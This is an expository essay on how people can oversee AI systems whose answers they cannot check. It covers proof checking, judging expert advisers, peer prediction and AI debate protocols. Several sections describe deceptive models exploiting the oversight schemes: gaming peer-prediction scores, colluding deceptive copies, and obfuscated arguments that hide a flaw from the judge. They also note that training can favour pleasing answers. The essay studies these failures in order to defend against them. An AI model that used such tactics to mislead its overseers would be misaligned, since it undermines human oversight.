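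A proof checker reduces the overseer's task from judging a proof, which may run to thousands of lines, to judging a statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work, but the overseer still has to decide whether a definition captures what people mean, which is similar to the task that gave Meno so much trouble. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) observe that people find it extremely hard to think of an analysis of a concept that has no counterexamples, moderately hard to think of a counterexample to someone else's analysis, and trivial to confirm a counterexample they are given. If the same is true of formal statements, overseers can benefit from a second person or AI system that looks for cases the statement gets wrong. For example, it might point out that a statement about Navier–Stokes permits an infinite force, and the overseer could confirm this by reading one line. If the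 search finds nothing, that is some evidence that the statement is right, but its strength depends on how good the search was.

### Whether checking is usually easier

Matrix products and formal proofs might be exceptions in being easier to check than to produce, but Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating something is easier than producing it in a very wide range of activities. His examples included NP problems, consumer products, sports and academic research. Spectators who could never play at the players' level can see who is winning, and reviewing a paper takes far less work than writing one.

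Jason Wei, another AI researcher, made a similar case in 2025 with a scale of tasks. At one end are Sudoku puzzles and the code of a large website, which take much longer to produce than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is near the middle, because the obvious check is to add them again. At the other end is an essay full of dubious factual claims, which takes much longer to check than to write. Wei also noted that preparation can make checking easier, because anyone can use an answer key or a set of tests for a program once somebody has written it. This helps an overseer a great deal, but somebody competent has to do part of the overseer's work in advance.

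John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that the appeal to NP is circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints the number 1, but impossible in general to check whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

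Wentworth is right that NP provides no evidence about problems outside it. His counterexample is less damaging to overseers than it looks, because they don't have to accept every program that stops. They could accept only programs whose loops have a fixed limit, or that come with a proof of stopping that Lean can check. This would lower their true-acceptance rate, possibly by a lot, but keep their false-acceptance rate near zero. The policy works only where answerers can supply this kind of evidence, and nobody knows, for example, what a proof that a merger is good for consumers would look like.

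Leike's examples are mostly about effort, and an overseer can save effort without becoming accurate. A reviewer may spend a day on a paper that took a year to produce, but we can't tell from that how many wrong papers the reviewer lets through. Sports spectators can tell who is winning because the rules produce a score, but few of them could say whether the coach chose the right tactics.

Translation shows why the effort of checking an answer should be considered separately from the competence it requires. *LLM's Verification Problem* classes translation as a task where checking is almost as hard as doing, because being sure of a translation would require translating the text again. This is probably too strong for someone fluent in both languages, who can compare two paragraphs faster than they could write one. But such a person must know the original language about as well as a translator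 does. An overseer who knows only the language of the translation can judge whether it reads well, but that doesn't rule out a fluent mistranslation.

In another of the post's examples, the only obstacle to checking is effort. A model goes through a million PDF files, finds a particular table in each and copies out one number. Anyone who can read a table could check an answer, but opening the file and finding the table is most of the work. The overseer could ask the model to give the page number as well, so that they don't have to search for the table. They could also check a random sample of the answers. If all 300 answers in a sample are correct, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the million are wrong, although the sample doesn't show which ones.

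The post's examples of easy checks can miss errors. It suggests checking a web search by opening the address to see whether the page exists, which catches invented pages but not real pages that fail to support the claim. It also suggests running code against tests written by a language model, but if the model misinterpreted the user's request, its tests may contain the same mistake. The post raises a related concern that when checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds by verifying the first.

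### Checks that take the competence to do the work

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, applies the distinction to university mathematics, where students increasingly have AI systems do the calculations. Some checks are "bounded", meaning that a student can carry them out with little effort and without reconstructing the answer. Suppose a system's answer is that multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the column (1, 1) triples the column. The student can check this by doing the multiplication and getting (3, 3), even without knowing how to find such columns, which are called eigenvectors.

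Other checks, such as deciding whether a model suits the situation, are "unbounded". Osano's example is a population that might grow exponentially or might grow logistically, slowing as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000, logistic growth at a population of 10 is still 99 per cent as fast as exponential growth, so early data will hardly distinguish the two. At 500 it is half as fast. An AI system could solve the exponential equation correctly, and its solution would pass when the student substituted it back into that equation. The student needs to know something about food and space, and about how such limits appear in a formula, to see that the equation is wrong. Osano argues that such checks take roughly as much competence as producing the answer, and frequently more, since avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one.

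Students may have learned to verify mathematics largely by doing the calculations and proofs that they now hand over to AI systems. This is a problem for the plan to have AI systems do the mathematics while people verify it. Osano compares it with the "ironies of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automating the routine parts of a job leaves the operator to monitor the machine, but lack of practice weakens the skills that monitoring requires.

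Osano's main experimental evidence is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary-school students. Students with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better in practice sessions, but then did worse on an exam without it than students who had never had the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse on the exam. The exam tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could recognise wrong solutions, so the experiment directly supports only the first half of Osano's argument. For the second half, Osano relies partly on a 2003 study by Selden and Selden, which found that undergraduates could be poor at judging whether a purported proof was valid and might go by its format and symbols. Osano leaves open whether people must learn to verify by doing the work themselves or have only learned that way so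 far.

Osano also counts the validity of a proof step among the unbounded checks. That is true of a proof on paper, but once someone has written the proof in Lean, the kernel can check every step. Formal checking can't settle the choice between exponential and logistic growth, because that depends on the population and not on what follows from the equation. Osano says students should delegate only what they can verify independently. By this rule, a student who can only substitute a solution back into its equation may let an AI system solve the equation, but not choose it.

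## Judging the adviser when the answer cannot be judged

Few people could follow Osano's rule outside a classroom. Patients who cannot verify a diagnosis still have to decide whether to accept it, and most do so by judging the doctor. Such deference is only as reliable as their estimate of how often the doctor is right.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, and cannot become an expert in time.

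The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can have reasons to believe that one expert's reasons are better than another's. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is weaker when the adviser is an AI system.

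Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. The novice can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers. Goldman counts such rebuttals as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Rebuttals are weaker evidence of a language model's expertise, because a model can write a fluent rebuttal of almost anything in seconds, correct or not.

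Credentials summarize other experts' opinions. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A good score is useful evidence that the system will answer similar questions well, if the answer key is right and the system did not see it in training.

As an example of bias, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's developer also has commercial interests, and training on human approval can favour answers that people like to hear. A second opinion from a competitor's system may not reveal this bias towards pleasing answers, since developers use similar training methods. Goldman makes a similar point about biases that affect a whole discipline,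 which novices find very hard to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Judging them seems to require expertise too, because someone has to know whether the expert's past answers were right. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Most people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts. When an expert has to choose among thousands of possible answers, as a doctor does with medicines, repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

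This evidence is most reliable for AI systems, and in one respect it is easier to get. A juror cannot investigate an expert witness's past, but an overseer can ask an AI system a thousand settled questions in an afternoon. If it answers 950 correctly, the prior odds that it will answer another question of the same kind correctly are about 19 to 1. It is hard, however, to decide which questions are of the same kind. Settled questions are probably easier, on average, than unsettled ones. Developers also replace their models so often that the record may belong to an earlier version.

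### How much agreement adds

It seems natural to ask more advisers and go with the majority. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when this works. If advisers X and Y both endorse a claim, then

**odds that the claim is true = prior odds × *a* × *b***

Here *a* is the probability that X endorses the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that X endorses it if it is false. The factor *b* is the same ratio for Y, given that X has endorsed the claim.

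Suppose that the prior odds are even, and that each adviser endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so *a* is 4. If the advisers err independently, *b* is also 4, and the odds that a claim endorsed by both is true are 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If Y always repeats X, Y's agreement adds no evidence, so *b* is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent, the same as with X's endorsement alone. If Y repeats X half the time and otherwise judges independently, Y agrees with X on 90 per cent of the true claims that X endorses and 60 per cent of the false ones, so *b* is 1.5 and the probability is 86 per cent.

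Goldman's example of complete dependence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers gives a novice no more evidence than the guru's word alone. For the same reason, Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. It could fail if followers choose their guru carefully, since attracting careful people would be some evidence that he is reliable. Copies of an AI system do not choose one another, so Goldman's argument seems right for them. Ten copies may give different answers because the system picks its words partly at random, and agreement among them helps to rule out accidental slips. But if training has left the system with a false belief, all ten copies will have it. Systems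 from different developers are more independent than copies, but not fully independent if they learned from much the same text.

### Cognitive islands

Track records require results that outsiders can recognise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers subjects without such results in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A cognitive island is a subject in which only experts can recognise expertise. It is subtle, meaning it has no test of expertise whose result an outsider could read, and isolated, meaning it has no links to another subject with such a test.

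Car repair is not subtle, because the owner can see whether the car runs. Particle physics is subtle, because outsiders cannot judge a paper on it. But it is not isolated, because the engineers who build nuclear reactors rely on it, and outsiders can see that the reactors work. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely islands, meaning fields that are both subtle and isolated. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on jazz criticism.

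A field can stop being subtle. Nguyen calls number theory subtle because outsiders cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage, but they now can if the proof is written in Lean and they understand the statement it proves. A field can also be an island for only a while. Nguyen mentions high-end finance before the mortgage crash, and he calls fields that are this hard for outsiders to check cognitive swamps.

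The philosopher Michael Cholbi had argued that moral experts are useless even if they exist, because non-experts cannot identify them and experts do not need them. This argument resembles Meno's dilemma, and Nguyen's reply resembles Fine's. Nguyen argues that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts, and that partial experts can both recognise good advisers and benefit from them. In one of his cases, a man knows that he often misjudges what is racially insensitive. He trusts a friend on this because the friend has shown good judgement on moral questions that the man can assess.

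A second difficulty is that if people judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them, they could apparently never find anyone wiser than themselves. Nguyen answers that people can also consider how the agreement came about. A student may disagree with a supervisor at first, then hear the supervisor's argument and accept that it is better than their own. If this keeps happening, the student has good reason to think that the supervisor knows more.

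### Runaway echo chambers

In both of these cases people use their own judgement to choose an adviser, which is safe only if that judgement is mostly sound. If it isn't, the result can be what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, in which people's errors lead them to bad advisers, who deepen the errors. This can happen to people who rely on experts to check their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and have no independent way to discover a mistake. They need not be lazy or closed-minded, and nobody has to deceive them.

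A small difference at the start can be enough. Imagine that strict and lenient moralists give opposite answers to each of 100 yes-or-no questions about when it is acceptable to lie. Suppose the lenient moralists are always right, but nobody can check this. Maya and Tom give the same answer to 90 of the questions, and half of those shared answers are right. On the other ten, Maya is right and Tom is wrong, so she has 55 right answers and he has 45.

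Each of them now looks for an adviser. Maya agrees with the lenient moralists on 55 questions and with the strict ones on 45, so she trusts the lenient ones. Tom's numbers are the other way round, and he trusts the strict ones. Each then adopts the chosen adviser's answer on a third of the questions where they still differ from that adviser, and later does so again:

| | Maya's right answers | Tom's right answers | Questions on which they disagree |
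|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| After one round of advice | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| After two rounds | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Maya and Tom have followed the same procedure. Each now agrees with their chosen adviser 80 per cent of the time, up from 55, and could easily take this as a sign of having chosen well. They cannot settle their dispute by consulting an expert, because they disagree about who the experts are. If Tom had started with 51 right answers, he would have chosen the lenient moralists and improved along with Maya.

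Partial beliefs fail here because they are biased, not because they are incomplete. Someone who is right on 60 per cent of such questions, and whose errors fall at random, has less than a 2 per cent chance of agreeing more often with the wrong school over 100 questions, and comparing more answers lowers that chance. For someone like Tom, who is right on only 45 per cent, comparing more answers raises it, from about 82 per cent over 100 questions to 99.9 per cent over 1,000.

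Nguyen sees no simple cure. One proposal is that people should stop filtering and let everyone influence them. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, this spread true beliefs only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

### Ranking advisers by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction is meant to rank advisers without using the overseer's beliefs about the subject. Economists developed it to get honest answers from groups of people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. The idea is that people who know more can often predict what people who know less will say, but not the other way round.

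Qiu and colleagues illustrated this with a geometry problem in their presentation at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The people who set this problem for the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, got it wrong.

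Suppose Alice answers 4 and Bob answers 3, and each also predicts the other's answer. Alice knows the tempting mistake and predicts that Bob will say 3. Bob sees no difficulty and predicts that Alice will say 3 as well. The simplest rule, which an overseer can apply without knowing any geometry, ranks Alice higher because she predicted Bob's answer and he failed to predict hers.

The rule can also favour a crank. Suppose Bob gives the correct answer, 4, and expects the same from Alice. Alice answers 5 because of her own mistaken theory, but she knows the textbook answer and predicts that Bob will say 4. The rule again ranks Alice higher, and this time she is wrong. The rule assumes that the advisers are honest, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know, which excludes cranks. Qiu and colleagues point out that a dishonest adviser could exploit the rule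 by predicting the other's answer honestly and answering the question at random.

Their full method therefore doesn't ask the advisers for predictions. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely Bob's answer is before and after it sees Alice's. Alice's score is

**log (probability of Bob's answer after seeing Alice's) − log (probability of Bob's answer before)**

With natural logarithms, she scores about 0.92 if her answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and about −0.69 if it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. Each model's score is its average over all such pairings. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They also prove an approximate version for models with differing beliefs, if the group is large and varied.

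Qiu and colleagues also tested the method in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor was about sixty times smaller than the model. It worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In other tests, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak predictor has to rely heavily on the answers it sees, so misleading answers harm its predictions more and get lower scores.

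The method does badly when many advisers are deceptive. In a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The proofs do not cover advisers who collude.

Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The choice of predictor mattered too. Scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers when the predictor had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and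 keeping the best. This is sensible, but the overseer then needs a track record after all. Peer prediction is also least convincing in subjects close to Nguyen's islands.

### Buying work one cannot judge

AI researchers have argued over whether people can hand difficult work to a more capable party at all. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the task is possible in principle.

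Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because this client has at least found a real expert. People who understand so little might just as easily hire someone equally ignorant, or someone who hides the problems. They may also never learn that the work is bad, so they cannot improve by trial and error. He expects the same to happen to people who ask AI systems how to make AI safe without understanding the subject.

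Critics replied that the same argument would rule out most office work, which consists of thinking that someone has paid someone else to do. No single person could design every part of an iPhone, but anyone can see that it makes calls and plays music. A later review of the essay adds that if recognising good ideas were no easier than inventing them, someone who solved a hard problem could never convince anyone else.

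Wentworth answered that buyers are mostly safe when they buy something standardised, because other experts notice bad work even if the buyers do not. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. He thinks custom work often turns out badly, as when his uncle, who runs a septic business, paid someone to write an app to track customers and got a slow, buggy mess.

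The uncle noticed that the app was slow, so he could judge part of the result. He could not tell in advance which developers were competent, and he could not afford to pay one after another to build the whole app. AI systems make new attempts much cheaper, which helps with faults he can see, but not with a fault that nothing on the screen shows, such as a leak of his customers' addresses.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. Readers objected that checking a solution can be easier than producing one without being easy. Wentworth replied that his argument does not require most properties to be hard to check, because people cannot safely outsource work if safety depends on even one property they cannot verify.

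This is a strong point about safety, and the iPhone example does not refute it. Buyers can see that a phone makes calls, but not that its battery won't catch fire in two years. For that they rely on testing laboratories and the record of earlier phones, which is Goldman's kind of evidence. A new kind of AI system may have no comparable record. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position. It is more optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual research, and suggests that progress on the first kind could help with the second.

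Wentworth's remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject. He expects even partial understanding to help, because each improvement makes clients somewhat more likely to notice a mistake. That is plausible when their beliefs only have gaps, but Tom's beliefs about lying were just as complete as Maya's. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blames ugly American cars on companies run by people with bad taste. Such people have plenty of opinions about design and use those opinions to choose their designers.

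## Splitting a hard answer into claims the overseer can judge

An overseer who can judge neither an answer nor the answerer may still be able to judge small parts of the answer. Someone who couldn't audit a company can probably tell whether one email promises a customer a refund. Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed several methods that rely on decomposition, which means replacing a hard question with simpler ones whose answers settle it. The simpler questions can be split in turn, so the argument forms a tree with the original question at its root. The questions at the ends of the branches, called leaf questions, should be easy enough for the overseer to answer directly.

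### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a way to train an AI system on questions too hard for its overseer. The overseer splits a question into subquestions, the system answers them, and the overseer combines the results. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it for harder subquestions in the next round. If every question splits into ten, an answer after six rounds may rest on a million simpler answers that nobody has looked at together. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a related idea, factored cognition, in which a person breaks a task into pieces that each take a manageable time.

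Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. In this method, people first train AI helpers on narrow tasks they can judge, then use the helpers to judge harder work. Someone assessing a computer chip design might have one helper estimate the chip's speed and another estimate its heat output.

In both methods, the overseer has to find a useful way to split the problem. This can be the hardest part, and in the *Meno*, Socrates had to do it for the boy. In debate, two AI systems with opposite interests split the problem instead.

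### Two debaters and one leaf

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. An overseer reads the exchange and picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

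Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The overseer might feel ready to decide after the first two answers, or after hearing about the passport, but would be missing a relevant fact each time. Irving and colleagues would therefore let the debate run until one side no longer expects to change the overseer's mind.

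A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose an overseer wants to know how many of a company's million emails contain a binding promise to a customer. Alice says 41,207. She divides the emails into ten groups of 100,000 and gives a count for each. The overseer checks that the counts add up to 41,207. Bob, who says the total is 41,206, picks the group whose count he disputes. Alice divides that group into ten groups of 10,000 and gives their counts. The groups shrink to 1,000, 100 and 10 emails, and after Bob's sixth choice a single email is left. Alice says it contains a binding promise and Bob says it doesn't. The overseer reads the email and decides who is right.

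This tree splits ten ways at each of six levels, so it has a million (10⁶) leaves. At 30 seconds per email, reading them all would take more than four years of full-time work. In the debate, the overseer does six sums and reads one email.

The overseer can learn a lot about Alice's total from the verdict on that email because of how the debaters arrived at it. If her total is wrong, at least one of her ten counts must be wrong too, and the same holds at every level below. If Bob finds a wrong count at each level, he will end at an email she misclassified. If all her counts are right, he can only end at an email she classified correctly. Alice therefore does best to give the right total at the start.

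Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image, and identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but on only 74.4 per cent if it did not. Committing to an answer makes lying harder because the liar can't change its answer to fit the pixels revealed.

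### What debate can verify in principle

The class PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

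Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. For each type of question, there is a judge *H* that works quickly and for which

**the answer to *q* is yes if and only if ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1**

Here *q* is the question, Alice makes the statements *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, and Bob makes the ones in between. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and *H* = 1 means the judge sides with Alice. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good next statement, and so on until she wins.

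If Alice speaks alone, the judge can confirm a "yes" answer to an NP problem by checking short evidence, such as a timetable without clashes. With Bob, the judge can also check some answers that have no short evidence. When Alice reports that no timetable exists, Bob can try to produce one. If Bob would have found a timetable had one existed, his failure gives the judge good reason to believe Alice.

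The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always applies *H* correctly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates in ordinary language and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. One of their examples shows how much computation Bob may need. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and Bob repeatedly picks the half of the range where her count is wrong. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. But Bob has to know the correct count for each half, and the time needed to compute it with the best known method grows exponentially with the number of digits.

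### Debaters with limited time

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the overseer judges only that step. Bob must read and check the argument, but he never has to solve anything harder than the original problem. The rules also allow cross-examination, where one side questions a copy of the other that has not seen the debate, so that a liar can't adapt its story to what has already been said.

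Suppose that working out the answer takes *T* steps, some of which consist of asking for a human judgement, and that each question to a human has length *l*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that there is a debate with cross-examination that always reaches the right verdict at the following cost:

| | At most a fixed multiple of |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | *T* log *T* |
| Overseer's time | *l* log *T* |
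| Number of human judgements | 1 |

The last row means that an argument with a billion steps needs no more human judgements than one with a thousand. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

The steps can be instructions in ordinary language. One example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan that includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws, and she shows the text behind each decision. If Bob disputes her decision to leave out a study, human raters judge only whether the study has the flaw she named. Another version of the theorem covers cases in which Alice thinks of the plan herself and has to justify it.

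The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict every human judgement correctly and that people always give the same answer to the same question, though a companion theorem allows for answers that vary at random. It also assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. The million-email example meets this last condition, since Alice can list a million classifications and a patient reader could go through them.

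### How much the overseer has to read

Even an overseer who judges a single leaf has to read enough to know which leaf it is. In the email debate, Bob chooses among ten options six times, so there are a million possible sequences of choices. Specifying one takes about 20 yes-or-no choices, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of count into a general measure in *Debate is efficient with your time*. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict.

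Suppose that a circuit of *s* simple logic gates could compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number, then the gate's output and its two inputs, so

**DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3**

For a circuit with a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. The main theorem extends the method to every problem that debate can decide efficiently:

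**PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}**

Here *n* is the length of the question in bits, and O(log *n*) means at most a fixed multiple of log *n*. The suffix "/poly" means the judge may also use a reference table of moderate size, prepared in advance for all questions of the same length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a question a million bits long, a judge needs at least about 20 queries when the answer depends on every bit. They conclude that about 20 are enough however complex the problem, but their upper bound varies with the problem. It is 43, still very few, if the judge's own check would take a circuit with a trillion gates.

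The theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also measures the judge's work by how much the judge reads, not by how hard the judgement is. The judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol finishes by checking one logic gate, while the judge in the email debate has to decide what counts as a binding promise. They list the effort required for such human judgements among their open problems.

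### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An argument often can't be written out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning may be short in a form AI systems can follow, but far too long to produce once every step is simple enough for a human. The debaters then have to split the argument during the debate, and Bob has to know where to look for the mistake.

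In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates with human judges and debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this "obfuscated arguments" problem and thought it might limit amplification as well.

Prime numbers provide an example. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2 to the power 8,050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. A computer can calculate this instantly, but the result doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97. Those are easy to find because the number is small. For the product of two 300-digit primes, a similar test is still quick, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

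Suppose Alice claims this product is prime. She divides the range in which its smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters have run the test and know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Alice then divides whichever interval Bob picks into ten again.

In this case, Bob could show the overseer the test instead. Often he will have no such alternative and can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The overseer can't accept this complaint on its own, because Bob could make it just as easily about a correct argument. Suppose an argument has a million leaves, one of them is false, and the conclusion needs them all. If Bob has to guess at each of the six levels, he reaches the false leaf in one debate out of a million. Lying is then far easier than refuting a lie, and training would reward Alice for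 lying because she wins all the other debates.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a way to win without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into claims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice picks a claim, says whether his estimate is too low or too high, and splits that claim in turn. She gains points if the estimates at the next level, or the overseer's judgement at the leaf, move in the direction she predicted, and loses points otherwise. Later levels carry more points, so Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth at the end.

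Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the overseer can settle whichever claim Alice picks. If she says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten in which the claim is true, and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is

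**0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0**

Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows something about where the flaw is that Bob's estimates do not reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find estimates Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using only a limited amount of computing beyond hers.

The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten claims are true and the answer depends on every one of them. Bob can pretend that exactly one is false and again give each a probability of 0.9. He then rejects a correct answer completely, although each of his estimates is off by only 0.1. If he spreads his doubt evenly over a million leaves, each estimate is off by only a millionth, and Alice earns almost nothing for being right.

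The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that can survive small errors in their parts. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*,

**probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε***

When the conclusion needs all ten claims, *ρ* is 10, because a doubt of 0.1 about each claim can add up to a doubt of 1 about the conclusion. If the conclusion needs only five true claims and eight are true, four of the eight would have to be false to change it, so *ρ* is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A doubt of 0.1 about each claim then creates a doubt of at most 0.2 about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority would disappear if a sixth of all the studies were wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

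Their main theorem concerns trees with *d* levels. An honest Alice earns at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average if she has a *ρ*-stable way of splitting the question and can answer every claim in it. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her to

**average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η***

Bob can make the margin *η* as small as he likes, though a smaller margin requires him to do more computing. Alice can therefore earn the most by answering correctly.

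The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if her argument is unstable. But Alice also loses if she defends a correct answer that has only unstable arguments in its favour. Instability therefore lowers the overseer's true-acceptance rate without raising the false-acceptance rate. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the debate protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

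The guarantee is an average over many questions, which is enough to steer training, but an overseer can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is correct. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of branches. For ten branches this exceeds a billion, so in practice the result is about trees that branch very little. The July 2026 version corrects the original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

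### The best possible protocol for stable arguments

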